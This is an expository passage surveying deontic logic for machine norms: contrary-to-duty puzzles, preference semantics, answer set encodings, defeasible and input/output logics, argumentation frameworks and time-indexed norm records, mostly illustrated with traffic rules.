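In Forrester's puzzle, carrying out Doe's fallback duty breaks the primary rule, whereas Chisholm's Jones could keep quiet, as his fallback duty requires, and still go to help. Forrester's puzzle also has no counterpart to Chisholm's sentence 2, so blocking the step to $Ot$ resolves Chisholm's contradiction but not Forrester's. Traffic rules can have the same structure as Forrester's puzzle. Suppose a car must not enter the junction ahead of a north-south vehicle, but must cross quickly if it does. Crossing quickly involves entering, so the standard logic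 would derive a duty to enter.

Joaquin, in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, reports that Castañeda called this "the deepest paradox of deontic logic" in a 1985 talk, but Joaquin thinks the puzzle is ill-formulated. The derivation fails if line 4 does not follow from lines 2 and 3, or if we drop the inheritance rule, though dropping it has the same drawback here as in Ross's letter puzzle. Another reply is that the killing is just a condition of the duty, which concerns only the manner of killing. This is plausible for the murder, but anyone writing norms for a program would have to separate the act from its manner in every rule of this kind.

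### Ranking the worlds

In Bengt Hansson's semantics, $O(p \mid q)$ is true if $p$ holds in all the best worlds where $q$ holds. This semantics can represent one violation as worse than another. In *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, Parent (2021) works through Chisholm's example using four worlds.

| World | Jones goes ($h$) | Jones tells them ($t$) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
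| $w_1$ | yes | yes | best |
| $w_2$ | yes | no | in between |
| $w_3$ | no | no | in between |
| $w_4$ | no | yes | worst |

The four sentences become $Oh$, $O(t \mid h)$, $O(\neg t \mid \neg h)$ and $\neg h$.

- $Oh$ is true because Jones goes in the best world overall, $w_1$.
- $O(t \mid h)$ is true because the best world in which he goes is also $w_1$, where he tells them.
- $O(\neg t \mid \neg h)$ is true because the best world in which he stays at home is $w_3$, where he keeps quiet.
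- $\neg h$ is true at $w_3$ and $w_4$.

All four sentences are therefore true at $w_3$ and $w_4$, so they are consistent. The two conditional duties are also no longer redundant, because swapping $w_3$ and $w_4$ in the ranking makes only the third sentence false, and swapping $w_1$ and $w_2$ makes only the second false. The four sentences are also jointly satisfiable in the preference-based logic of *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014).

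The ranking also deals with Forrester's puzzle. If worlds without a killing rank first, those with a gentle killing second and those with a violent killing last, then $O\neg k$ and $O(g \mid k)$ are true and $Ok$ is false. The odd formula $O(k \mid k)$, or "given that Doe kills her, he ought to kill her", is also true in every such model, but only because the best worlds with a killing are worlds with a killing. No unconditional duty follows from it.

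### What Jones ought to do now

Suppose Jones has decided to stay at home and wonders whether to tell his neighbours he is coming. He shouldn't, but the ranking makes $Ot$ true, because he tells them in $w_1$, and makes $O\neg t$ false. Parent points out that the approach only works because factual detachment, the step from $\neg h$ and $O(\neg t \mid \neg h)$ to $O\neg t$, is invalid in it. The semantics also has to block the step from $Ot$ to $O(t \mid \neg h)$, which would contradict the third sentence. So the sentences are consistent, but Jones can't conclude from them that he shouldn't tell his neighbours.

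The compromise from the previous section, which allows detachment once a condition is settled, gives that conclusion. When the last train has left and Jones can no longer go, $w_1$ and $w_2$ drop out of the comparison. The best remaining world is $w_3$, so he ought not to tell them. But $Oh$ has also become false. That may be fine for a favour to neighbours, but it seems wrong if Jones is a firefighter who missed the train to a fire, because he still has the duty and is in breach of it. *Testing LaTeX* (2022), an unsigned philosophy paper posted under a placeholder title, makes this objection with both versions of Jones.

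Time cannot be the whole explanation. The same paper repeats Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot's example of the rules for a holiday cottage. There ought to be no dog. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, and if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign. In the example there is a dog, so the rule against dogs and the duty to put up a sign apply at the same moment, whether or not anyone can remove the dog.

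In 2002, José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed separate operators for ideal and actual obligations. They distinguish what is fixed given the agents' decisions from what would be fixed whatever the agents decided. If you have decided to break your promise but could still keep it, your ideal obligation is to keep it and not apologise, while your actual obligation is to apologise. These obligations don't contradict each other because they use different operators, and breaking the promise still counts as a violation in the logic.

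The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation is supposed to guide action. The objection has some force against an account of ordinary language, but it matters less for software, where a designer can have the controller act on the actual obligations and use the ideal ones to log violations.

### Encoding the puzzles as penalties

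An agent also needs a way to compute its duties quickly. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses answer set programming (ASP). In ASP, a programmer describes a problem with logical rules, and a solver searches for "answer sets", which are collections of facts that satisfy those rules. An ordinary constraint eliminates every answer set that breaks it, whereas a weak constraint only adds a penalty. Each penalty has a weight and a level, and the solver minimises the total weight at the highest level first, then at the next level down.

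All the encodings share a common core. For each action, the solver guesses whether the action is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. The core excludes answer sets in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent omits an obligatory action or does a forbidden one. It also attaches a small penalty, at level 1, to every obligation and prohibition, so that the solver does not add them without a reason.

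Norms then enter as weak constraints at higher levels. Their general pattern for a contrary-to-duty obligation penalises an answer set if the agent does not do the first action and the second is not obligatory. Applied to Jones, with weight 1 at level 2 for each norm, the patterns give these penalties:

| Norm | The penalty applies if |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go | going is not obligatory |
| If he goes, he ought to tell them | he goes and telling is not obligatory |
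| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them | he does not go and telling is not forbidden |

If Jones is free to choose, then in the best answer set going and telling are both obligatory, he does both, and the total penalty at level 2 is 0. If the program also states that he does not go, the core excludes any answer set with a duty to go, so the first penalty of 1 is unavoidable. The third penalty would raise that total to 2 if telling were not forbidden, so the solver picks the answer set in which telling is forbidden, with a total of 1.

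This is the right advice for Jones, and the solver derives it from the facts. But the answer set no longer contains his duty to go, much as in the compromise about settled facts. The violation appears only as a penalty, so a program that has to report violations would need to check the penalties too.

The 2023 paper lists Chisholm's and Forrester's puzzles but works through three others. In Ross's letter puzzle, the solver never derives a duty to burn the letter. In Plato's dilemma, a promise to meet a friend for dinner conflicts with a child's emergency, and the duty to help the child takes priority because its penalty has a higher level. The third, the fence scenario, has the structure of Forrester's puzzle. A cottage must have no fence unless it is by the sea, but if it has one, the fence must be white, and a white fence is still a fence.

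Hatschka and colleagues use the fence example to distinguish contrary-to-duty obligations from exceptions. If the rule were "there may be a fence if it is white", the owner of a white fence would violate nothing, but under the actual rules a white fence is still undesirable, though better than one of another colour. A fence by the sea violates no rule, so its colour should not matter. When they added the facts that the cottage was by the sea and had a fence, the solver returned two answer sets, neither of which contained a duty to make the fence white.

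*Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, 2022), the master's thesis behind the paper, covers twelve puzzles, including Chisholm's and Forrester's. It also encodes a simplified set of driving duties and checks the derived obligations in three situations. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) similarly treats norms as constraints that other considerations may pre-empt, and presents this as a way to avoid Chisholm's puzzle.

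The 2023 paper also tests the method on a learning agent that plays Pac-Man under a rule against eating ghosts. Over 1,000 games, the agent ate about 0.03 ghosts per game, compared with about 0.04 under an earlier supervisor based on defeasible deontic logic (a logic of rules with exceptions). An average game took 6.7 seconds instead of 10.1. When the rule protected only the blue ghost, the agent won 90.6% of games, compared with 94% under the earlier supervisor, probably because the new encoding led it to lose a game rather than eat the ghost. Another set of norms included a duty to stop for one move after eating a ghost, and the running time stayed the same.

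The method requires a weight and a level for every norm, so somebody has to decide how any two norms compare. Even simple norms in Pac-Man took many constraints to encode. The method also handles duties to maintain a condition awkwardly. To keep a child dry, for example, the agent has to avoid splashing the child and may also have to keep the child indoors when rain is coming.

### The second-best action

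Neufeld and Ciabattoni note in the Robohub article that contrary-to-duty obligations cause problems for many basic methods of safe reinforcement learning. These methods enforce constraints written in linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of states. "Always keep 10 metres" is such a constraint. If the gap falls below 10 metres even for a moment, the whole journey violates the constraint, whatever the car does afterwards. A controller that checks only whether the journey satisfies the constraint then has no basis for slowing down rather than holding its speed. Adding the second rule as another constraint doesn't help if the controller checks only whether both are satisfied, because the first has already been violated.

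The designer therefore has to rank imperfect outcomes, either by ordering possible worlds or by giving separate rules separate penalties. For the 10-metre rule, a short gap behind with growing room ahead must rank above a short gap behind with no extra room. This ranking would be needed even if the car were trained never to break the rule, because the driver behind can close the gap at any time.

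## Exceptions and conflicts between norms

Suppose a car is waiting at a red light when a police officer waves it on. If the wave is only a permission, it makes an exception to the rule that drivers must stop at red, and the driver breaks no rule whether she waits or goes. If the wave is an order, she has both a duty to stop and a duty to drive on, and she will violate one of them unless one takes precedence over the other. This is a normative conflict, which *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn et al., 2018) defines as a situation in which fulfilling one norm means violating another.

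A contrary-to-duty case is different again, because somebody has already broken a rule. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) explains that the new duty in such a case arises from a clash between what is the case and what ought to be. If the driver has run the light and now has to clear the junction, her new duty doesn't compete with the old one.

One section of a statute can contain both an exception and a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) uses the example of section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. A lender with a licence falls under the exception and owes no penalty. A lender without one has violated the prohibition and has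 a contrary-to-duty obligation to pay the penalty. Neither lender faces a conflict between norms, since both could have complied with every norm.

Terminology varies between authors. Santos and colleagues count a prohibition and a permission for the same act as a conflict. This case doesn't fit their own definition, because nobody can violate a permission. Liao and colleagues call clashing obligations "moral dilemmas" and reserve "normative conflict" for disagreements about institutional facts, such as whether a remark counts as blasphemy.

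### Finding conflicts

A direct conflict concerns the same behaviour by the same agent, as when one norm obliges the car to stop and another forbids it to stop. A program can find these conflicts by comparing the norms. An indirect conflict concerns different but related behaviours. Suppose a diversion sign obliges cars to turn left, another norm forbids them to enter the bus lane, and the only way to turn left is through the bus lane. A program can detect this conflict only if it also has information about the road layout. Some of the methods that Santos and colleagues surveyed therefore use an ontology, a formal description of a domain's concepts and how they relate. Two obligations can also conflict indirectly if the agent cannot carry out both at once.

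Many norms overlap only for some agents or at some times. For example, one norm might ban vehicles over 3 tonnes from a certain street between 8:00 and 18:00, while another requires any delivery vehicle crossing the town between 17:00 and 20:00 to use it. One technique, unification, treats the vehicle and the time as variables and computes the values that both norms cover. Here, the norms overlap for delivery vehicles over 3 tonnes crossing the town between 17:00 and 18:00.

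Designers can run such checks before the system starts or have the agents run them as they go, for instance before adopting a new norm. Checking in advance is safer where it's possible, because the agents then don't have to resolve conflicts under time pressure. For example, a designer can foresee that officers sometimes overrule traffic lights, even without knowing that one will be at a particular junction on a given day.

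### Changing a norm or ranking it

A designer who finds a conflict can change one of the norms, for example by exempting delivery vehicles from the weight limit. Most of the surveyed proposals instead rank the norms without changing them. Many borrow three principles from law. *Lex superior* gives priority to the norm from the higher authority, *lex posterior* to the more recent norm, and *lex specialis* to the more specific one.

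These principles can conflict. For example, an old city bylaw might require trams to keep moving through a red light at one junction, while a newer national law requires all vehicles to stop at red. Specificity favors the bylaw, but recency and authority favor the national law. A designer who adopts all three principles therefore also has to rank them.

Other proposals leave the choice to the agent. In the BOID architecture (named after beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires), the agent's type determines which of these override the others, so the desires of a "selfish" agent override its obligations. Another method adds the agent's motivation for fulfilling the first norm to its motivation for violating the second, and compares this total with the total for the opposite choice. These methods predict or control what the agent does but don't establish what it ought to do, so a selfish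 agent that drives through a red light has still violated a norm.

### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic makes the ranking part of the inference. A defeasible theory has three components:

$$D = (F, R, >)$$

$F$ is a set of facts, such as "the light is red". $R$ is a set of rules. The superiority relation $>$ lists which rules are stronger than others, and matters only when two applicable rules have opposite conclusions.

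Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish these types of rule:

- A strict rule ($\rightarrow$) has no exceptions. If something is an ambulance, it is a vehicle.
- A defeasible rule ($\Rightarrow$) supports its conclusion unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the light is red, the car ought to stop.
- A defeater ($\leadsto$) can block a conclusion but never supports one.

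Governatori and colleagues leave out strict rules to keep the definitions simple. They label each defeasible rule with the kind of conclusion it produces. The rule $a \Rightarrow_O b$ makes $b$ obligatory when $a$ holds, and $a \Rightarrow_P b$ makes $b$ explicitly permitted.

To prove an obligation defeasibly is to show that some rule supports it and that every rule against it fails. The notation is $+\partial_O q$ for "$q$ is defeasibly provable as an obligation" and $-\partial_O q$ for "the theory shows that no such proof exists". Write $\sim q$ for the opposite of $q$. Leaving aside rules with several conclusions in order, $+\partial_O q$ holds if $Oq$ is already a fact, or if all of the following are true:

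1. The facts do not already include $O{\sim}q$, $\neg Oq$ or $P{\sim}q$.
2. At least one obligation rule for $q$ is applicable, meaning that all its conditions hold.
3. Every rule for $\sim q$ either is inapplicable or is weaker than some applicable rule for $q$. If the opposing rule is a permission or a defeater, only an obligation rule can beat it.

The rule that beats an opponent need not be the rule that satisfied condition 2, so different rules for $q$ can beat different opponents.

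An explicit permission, $+\partial_P q$, has similar conditions. Unless $Pq$ is already a fact, the facts must not include $O{\sim}q$ or $\neg Pq$, some permission rule for $q$ must be applicable, and any obligation rule for $\sim q$ must be inapplicable or weaker than some applicable rule for $q$. Permissions for $\sim q$ don't matter, because the car can be permitted both to stop and to drive on.

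### The officer and the red light

Here is the junction as a defeasible theory, with the officer's wave as a permission:

$$F = \{\mathit{red}, \mathit{wave}\}$$

$$r_1: \mathit{red} \Rightarrow_O \mathit{stop}$$

$$r_2: \mathit{wave} \Rightarrow_P \neg\mathit{stop}$$

$$r_2 > r_1$$

The proof that the car may drive on goes as follows:

1. The facts include neither $O\,\mathit{stop}$ nor $\neg P\neg\mathit{stop}$, so nothing rules the permission out at the start.
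2. The officer is waving, so $r_2$ is applicable and supports $\neg\mathit{stop}$.
3. The only obligation rule for the opposite is $r_1$. It is applicable, because the light is red.
4. Since $r_2 > r_1$, the stronger rule $r_2$ beats $r_1$.
5. Therefore $+\partial_P \neg\mathit{stop}$.

The duty to stop also fails. To prove it, $r_1$ would have to beat $r_2$, and it doesn't, so the theory yields $-\partial_O\,\mathit{stop}$.

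If we delete only $r_2 > r_1$, step 4 fails. Rule $r_1$ is applicable and nothing beats it, so the result is $-\partial_P \neg\mathit{stop}$, and the car has no explicit permission to drive on. But the duty to stop still doesn't hold, because $r_1$ doesn't beat $r_2$ either. The table adds two further cases.

| Situation | Duty to stop | Explicit permission to drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, no officer | provable | not provable |
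| Officer waves, $r_2 > r_1$ | not provable | provable |
| Officer waves, no ranking | not provable | not provable |
| Officer waves, $r_1 > r_2$ | provable | not provable |

In the unranked case, the logic doesn't determine which kind of controller to use, so the designer has to decide. Neither stopping nor driving on can be proven prohibited, so both are weakly permitted. A controller that allows anything without a proven prohibition would let the car go through the light, although the rules haven't settled whether it may. A more cautious controller would go only on an explicit permission, so it would wait.

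The type of rule matters as much as the ranking. If the wave is encoded as an order, $\mathit{wave} \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{stop}$, that outranks $r_1$, the car *must* drive on. Governatori and colleagues warn against this encoding for a "U-turn permitted" sign, because it would oblige every driver who sees the sign to make a U-turn. A defeater, $\mathit{wave} \leadsto \neg\mathit{stop}$, removes the duty to stop unless $r_1$ outranks it, so no ranking is needed. Governatori and colleagues regard a defeater as another way to express a strong permission.

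If the facts are consistent and the ranking has no cycles, the logic never proves both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. To prove both, each side would need a stronger rule for every rule on the other side, which is impossible with finitely many rules unless the ranking has a cycle. A designer who ranks officers above lights, lights above road signs and road signs above officers loses this guarantee.

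The same language can express fallback duties. A rule with the conclusion $a \otimes b$ makes $a$ obligatory, and makes $b$ obligatory if the agent fails to do $a$. Governatori and colleagues give the example of an invoice that a customer must pay within seven days, or failing that with 5% interest, or failing that with 10%. If the designer writes three separate rules, a customer who pays late with 10% interest has broken two of them. Under a single rule with $\otimes$, the same customer has complied, though less well than someone who paid on time. Lawyers would probably prefer the single rule for a contract, but a prosecutor would be unlikely to accept that a dangerous driver who pays the fine has complied with the law.

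Governatori and colleagues show that the computation time grows only linearly with the size of the theory. A theorem prover called SPINdle carries out the computation. Neufeld and her colleagues have used the logic in a normative supervisor, which filters a learning agent's actions.

### Norms as input and output

In input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, a norm is a pair $(a, x)$, read as "if $a$, then $x$ is obligatory". The pair has no truth value, which avoids Jørgensen's dilemma, since nothing has to follow logically *from a norm*. A procedure takes a situation as input and produces the obligations that apply in it. For a set of norms $N$ and a set of input sentences $A$, Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, gives the simplest version as

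$$out_1(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))$$

where $Cn$ stands for "all logical consequences of". The procedure takes everything that follows from the situation, collects the conclusions of the norms whose conditions are met, and adds everything that follows from those conclusions.

The other main versions allow more inferences. Suppose drivers must stop at red and must stop at amber, and a sensor reading shows only that the light is one or the other. Under $out_1$, no duty follows, because neither condition is certain. $out_2$ allows reasoning by cases, so the duty to stop follows. $out_3$ reuses obligations as inputs, so if a car that stops must stop behind the line, a red light creates a duty to stop and a duty to stop behind the line. $out_4$ allows both kinds of inference. The version of defeasible deontic logic described above can't match $out_2$ in the sensor example, because its rules require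 each condition as a separate fact.

The norms aren't claims about the world, and the input doesn't reappear in the output, so a violation causes no contradiction. If killing is forbidden and someone kills, the output is the duty not to kill. Some older problems remain. All of these versions add the logical consequences of an obligation, so a duty to post a letter still implies a duty to post it or burn it. They also combine separate obligations, so a code that requires $p$ and requires $q$ also requires both together. *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (2023) lists a rule for conjunction among the basic rules of even the weakest system.

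Conflicts need more machinery. The basic pairs express only obligations, so take the officer's wave as an order:

$$N = \{(\mathit{red}, \mathit{stop}),\ (\mathit{wave}, \neg\mathit{stop})\}, \qquad A = \{\mathit{red}, \mathit{wave}\}$$

The output contains both $\mathit{stop}$ and $\neg\mathit{stop}$, and everything follows from a contradiction, so everything becomes obligatory. Constrained input/output logic prevents this by finding the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent, both internally and with a chosen set of constraints. Here there are two such sets, each containing one norm. The designer then has to decide how to combine their outputs. "Sceptical" output keeps only what the sets agree on, which here is only logical truths. "Credulous" output keeps whatever any of the sets produces, so $\mathit{stop}$ and $\neg\mathit{stop}$ both appear, as rival recommendations. If the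 designer ranks the officer's norm higher, only the set containing that norm is kept, and the car must drive on.

So without a ranking, the sceptical version leaves the car without instructions, as defeasible deontic logic does when the wave is an order and the rules are unranked. The credulous version at least lists the options, though it doesn't select one.

The constraints are usually the facts of the situation. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) justifies this with Bengt Hansson's view that the input is settled, so nobody can have a duty to undo it. In Chisholm's example, if Jones does not go to help, constrained output under $out_3$ or $out_4$ correctly yields a duty not to announce a visit. It also drops his duty to go, as does the penalty-based encoding in answer set programming.

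Steen wrote a program, *rio*, that lists all the obligations in a given situation, which is more useful to an agent than testing them one at a time. It supports sixteen combinations of output procedure and sceptical or credulous reasoning, some of which are equivalent. In the worst case, the number of consistency checks doubles with each norm added, so twenty norms could require about a million checks. A traffic code contains many more norms than that.

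### Reasons that attack one another

Formal argumentation compares the reasons behind norms. An argumentation framework is a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows are attacks. At the junction, one argument is that the car should stop because the light is red, and the other is that it should go because the officer waved. Each attacks the other by contradicting its conclusion, which is called rebutting.

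A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks a member. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. The junction has two preferred extensions, one with the argument for stopping and one with the argument for going. Ranking the officer higher removes the attack by the argument for stopping, so only the extension with the argument for going remains.

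But a new argument can also settle the question. Suppose the officer was waving to a colleague across the road. This argument attacks the step from the wave to the conclusion that the car should go, without contradicting the conclusion itself. Such an attack is called undercutting. Nothing attacks the new argument, so it defeats the argument for going and defends the argument for stopping. The car should therefore stop, even if officers outrank lights. An argument can also undermine another by attacking one of its assumptions, for example by showing that the person in uniform is not an officer.

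*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) applied this to machines that affect several parties. In the Jiminy architecture, each stakeholder supplies norms, and the system builds arguments from them. In the paper's example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana. The parents' norms support telling the parents and not the police, the manufacturer's norms support protecting the customer's privacy, and the law supports calling the police. The teenager argues that smoking for a medical purpose isn't illegal, which undercuts the legal argument, but an observation that the smoking is recreational defeats the teenager's argument.

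Two preferred extensions remain, one for calling the police and one against. The designers break the tie with an assumed ranking of the values behind the norms: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, service to consumers and health, from highest to lowest. The argument for calling the police promotes legality and health, while the arguments against promote every value except legality.

A ranking of single values doesn't determine how to compare sets of values, so the designer needs another principle. Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains a value that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks everything, so the house calls the police. Under the "elitist" principle, one set is at least as good as another if the other set contains some value that every value in the first matches or outranks. Both sets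 contain health, the lowest value, so each is at least as good as the other and the tie remains. Whether the house reports the teenager therefore depends on the designer's choice of principle, a technical decision that the family would probably never hear about.

The 2023 version by Liao and colleagues relies less on a fixed ranking. The system first compares the arguments that the stakeholders make separately, which may already resolve the dilemma. If it doesn't, the system combines the stakeholders' norms, which can produce arguments that none of them could make alone. In an example about a smart speaker, the manufacturer contributes the norm that registration in Norway counts as doing business legally there, and the law contributes the norm that doing business legally there requires compliance with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. Together, these norms produce an argument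 against the manufacturer's own norm that the speaker should collect data without permission when it detects a serious threat. The system applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in which context only if conflicts remain.

Argumentation makes explanations fairly easy, because the system can list the arguments that support a recommendation and show how each objection fails. But the stakeholders have to anticipate the sensitive situations and agree on which statements contradict each other. Argumentation is also closer to defeasible deontic logic than it appears. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) connects the two by translating a defeasible theory into an argumentation framework and treating whatever is defeasibly provable as obligatory.

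### Where the priorities come from

All of these methods need priorities as input, such as that a police officer outranks a traffic light. Defeasible deontic logic applies whatever list of pairs it is given as the superiority relation. Input/output logic needs a ranking of norms and a way to extend it to sets of norms, and the first version of Jiminy needs the same for values. Legal principles can supply part of the ranking. The officer's signal is more recent than the rule about red lights and more specific to the situation, so *lex posterior* and *lex specialis* both favour it, but the tram example showed that these principles don't always agree.

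A designer can avoid an explicit ranking by writing the exception into the rule, as Neufeld and colleagues suggest for logics that can't handle exceptions:

$$O(\mathit{stop} \mid \mathit{red} \wedge \neg\mathit{wave})$$

An exception can be written into the rule itself, so that the car must stop at red unless an officer waves it on. This works with simpler logics, but it still relies on a priority, because whoever wrote the rule had already decided that the officer's signal overrides the light. The rule also needs rewriting for every further exception, which Neufeld and colleagues describe as tedious but not impossible.

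Liao and colleagues avoid a global ranking of stakeholders because the stakeholders may not agree on one, comparing this to international law, where no country ranks above another. This seems right for a dispute between a family and a manufacturer. But when the first two methods fail, the outcome still depends on somebody's rules about precedence, which gives whoever writes them a good deal of power. Santos and colleagues found almost no attention to such moral questions in work on resolving conflicts, and concluded that no single method was best.

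Learning agents still need priorities between norms, because even an agent that puts compliance strictly ahead of its task must know which norm applies. Alcaraz points out that people often have to write the norms by hand, and that it can be even harder to find the reasons that cancel a norm and the further reasons that reinstate it. His thesis therefore includes an algorithm that extracts such reasons from data about past decisions. This saves labour, but the algorithm can only recover exceptions reflected in those decisions, so the priorities come from whoever made the decisions.

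## How multi-agent systems write norms down

After someone decides that officers outrank traffic lights, a running system still has to apply that decision to particular cars. Software that supervises a junction must track which driver has each duty, when the duty begins and ends, and what follows if the driver breaks it. The formula $O(\mathit{stop} \mid \mathit{red} \wedge \neg\mathit{wave})$ doesn't specify the driver or any times.

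Oren, Panagiotidi and colleagues (2008), in *Towards a Formalisation of Electronic Contracting Environments*, designed a record that holds this information. They wanted software to track the clauses of a contract, and they wrote each clause as a norm with five fields:

$$\langle \text{type},\ \text{activation},\ \text{condition},\ \text{expiration},\ \text{target} \rangle$$

A norm's type is either obligation or permission, and a prohibition is written as an obligation with a negated condition. The activation field describes when the norm comes into force, the condition is what it requires or allows, the expiration field describes when it stops applying, and the target is whoever the norm applies to.

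### A right-of-way rule as a record

The table shows the right-of-way rule in this format, along with a fallback duty for cars that have already cut in. The five-second limit is invented.

| Field | $n_1$: give way | $n_2$: clear the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Type | obligation | obligation |
| Activation | car $c$ is at the western line and vehicle $v$ is approaching from the north | $c$ is violating $n_1$ |
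| Condition | $c$ is outside the junction | $c$ is outside the junction, or less than 5 seconds have passed since activation |
| Expiration | $v$ has left the junction | $c$ has left the junction |
| Target | the controller of $c$ | the controller of $c$ |

These records are abstract because $c$ and $v$ are variables. When car 7 is at the line and van 3 approaches, the system creates an instance of $n_1$ for that pair. If a truck follows the van, the system creates another instance, and the duty towards the truck continues after the van has gone. Some formal languages do not handle multiple instances well. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) describes a contract language that easily expresses a duty to return a borrowed book, but needs complicated formulas to match several books with their returns.

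An instance stays active until it expires, even if its activation condition stops holding. In $n_1$, car 7 is no longer at the line once it has entered the junction, so if the duty lasted only as long as the activation condition, the car could end the duty by breaking it.

If car 7 waits until the van has left, the condition of $n_1$ holds throughout, and the instance expires as fulfilled. If the car cuts in, the records change as follows:

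| Second | Event | $n_1$ | $n_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Van 3 approaches, car 7 is at the line | active, condition true | inactive |
| 2 | Car 7 enters the junction | violated | active, condition true |
| 5 | Car 7 leaves the junction | active, condition true again | fulfilled, expires |
| 6 | Van 3 leaves the junction | expires | inactive |

Had car 7 still been in the junction at second 7, it would have violated $n_2$ as well.

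Oren and colleagues count an obligation as fulfilled if it expires at a moment when its condition holds. $n_1$, the car's duty to give way, therefore ends up fulfilled, although the car cut in front of the van. The definition suits their example, in which a repair company has to mend a car within seven days of the start of a contract. A company that misses the deadline is in violation until it finishes the repair, and a late repair then fulfils the clause. This lets the parties base a penalty on how long the violation lasted. But leaving the junction does not make cutting in harmless, so a traffic system would have to keep a separate log of past violations.

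Oren and colleagues don't include a response to violations in the record, so the contract needs another norm for that, such as $n_2$ or a duty to pay a fine. They also leave conflicts to other methods, such as the rankings in the previous section.

### Deadlines

The duty to give way and the duty to repair a car relate differently to time. A maintenance obligation requires $p$ to stay true until a deadline, whereas an achievement obligation requires the agent to bring $p$ about at least once before the deadline. If the duty starts at time $s$ and the deadline is $d$, the requirements are

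$$\text{maintenance: } p \text{ holds at every } t \in [s,d]$$

$$\text{achievement: } p \text{ holds at some } t \in [s,d]$$

An agent violates a maintenance obligation as soon as the required condition $p$ fails, but it violates an achievement obligation only if the deadline arrives and $p$ has never held.

Suppose the software checks $n_1$ as an achievement obligation. Car 7 is outside the junction at second 0, so the software marks the duty as fulfilled and records no violation when the car cuts in at second 2. The opposite mistake produces false reports of violations. If a customer has 30 days to pay an invoice and pays on day 20, a program that treats payment as a maintenance obligation will report a violation on day 0.

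The repair contract contains a version of this mistake. Its repair clause requires that either the seven days have not run out or the repair is done, which a program can correctly check at every moment. The fine clause requires only that the company has paid. Since Oren and colleagues count an active obligation as violated whenever its condition is false, the company violates this clause the moment the clause comes into force, before the company has had a chance to pay. Adding a time limit to the condition, as in $n_2$, fixes the problem.

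Nobody can ever be shown to have violated an achievement obligation that has no deadline. *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL* (Broersen, 2006) uses the example of a duty to stop smoking. If the duty is only to stop eventually, the smoker can always comply later.

Deadlines also differ in what happens once they have passed. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, add times to the defeasible rules of the previous section. They represent the invoice with one rule that starts the duty, a defeater that ends it and a rule that detects a violation:

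$$\mathit{invoice}{:}t \Rightarrow O\,\mathit{pay}{:}[t, \mathit{max}]$$

$$O\,\mathit{pay}{:}t,\ \mathit{pay}{:}t \leadsto \neg O\,\mathit{pay}{:}(t+1)$$

$$\mathit{invoice}{:}t,\ O\,\mathit{pay}{:}(t+31) \Rightarrow \mathit{violation}{:}(t+31)$$

Here $\mathit{max}$ is the last moment that the theory covers. If the invoice arrives on day 0 and the customer pays on day 20, the duty ends on day 21 and the violation rule never applies. If the customer doesn't pay, the duty still exists on day 31, so the theory yields a violation. The customer still has to pay, because the duty runs to $\mathit{max}$, not to the deadline.

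A wedding cake is different. The guests have no use for it after the party, so Governatori and colleagues have the duty to deliver it end at the wedding. A baker who misses that deadline has violated the duty but no longer has to deliver, and the customer may not have to pay.

One classification of deadlines uses four features: whether the norm is an obligation or a permission, whether it concerns achievement or maintenance, whether a violation brings an explicit sanction, and whether the duty or permission outlasts the deadline. Nine of the sixteen combinations make sense. A maintenance obligation that outlasts its deadline does not, for example, because the deadline is by definition when the obligation ends. The nine include permissions, such as a customer's right to return a product within 30 days.

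### From sensor readings to institutional facts

To apply $n_1$, the system must determine that a vehicle is approaching from the north, but the junction's equipment detects only something like a change of current in a wire loop under the road. Constitutive norms, or counts-as rules, make this link between brute facts, which hold whether or not any institution exists, and the institutional facts that regulative norms refer to. *Reasoning about constitutive norms in BDI agents* (2013) gives the familiar example that raising your arm at an auction counts as bidding.

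Such rules can form chains. InstAL, a framework for specifying institutions that Alechina and colleagues describe, computes these chains from events. A "generation" relation records which events count as which other events, and a "consequence" relation records which facts each event starts or ends. Suppose Ada, an officer on duty at the junction, raises her arm towards the west. A specification in this style could process the event as follows:

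1. A raised arm counts as a stop signal if the person is an officer on duty.
2. A stop signal towards the west counts as closing the western approach.
3. Closing the approach starts two facts, namely that the approach is closed and that cars arriving from the west have a duty to wait.

If a pedestrian makes the same gesture, step 1 fails and the drivers' duties don't change. Ada has an institutional power that the pedestrian lacks, the power to change other people's duties with her gesture. Legislation works the same way. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, gives the example of a parliament with the legal power to impose a universal speed limit.

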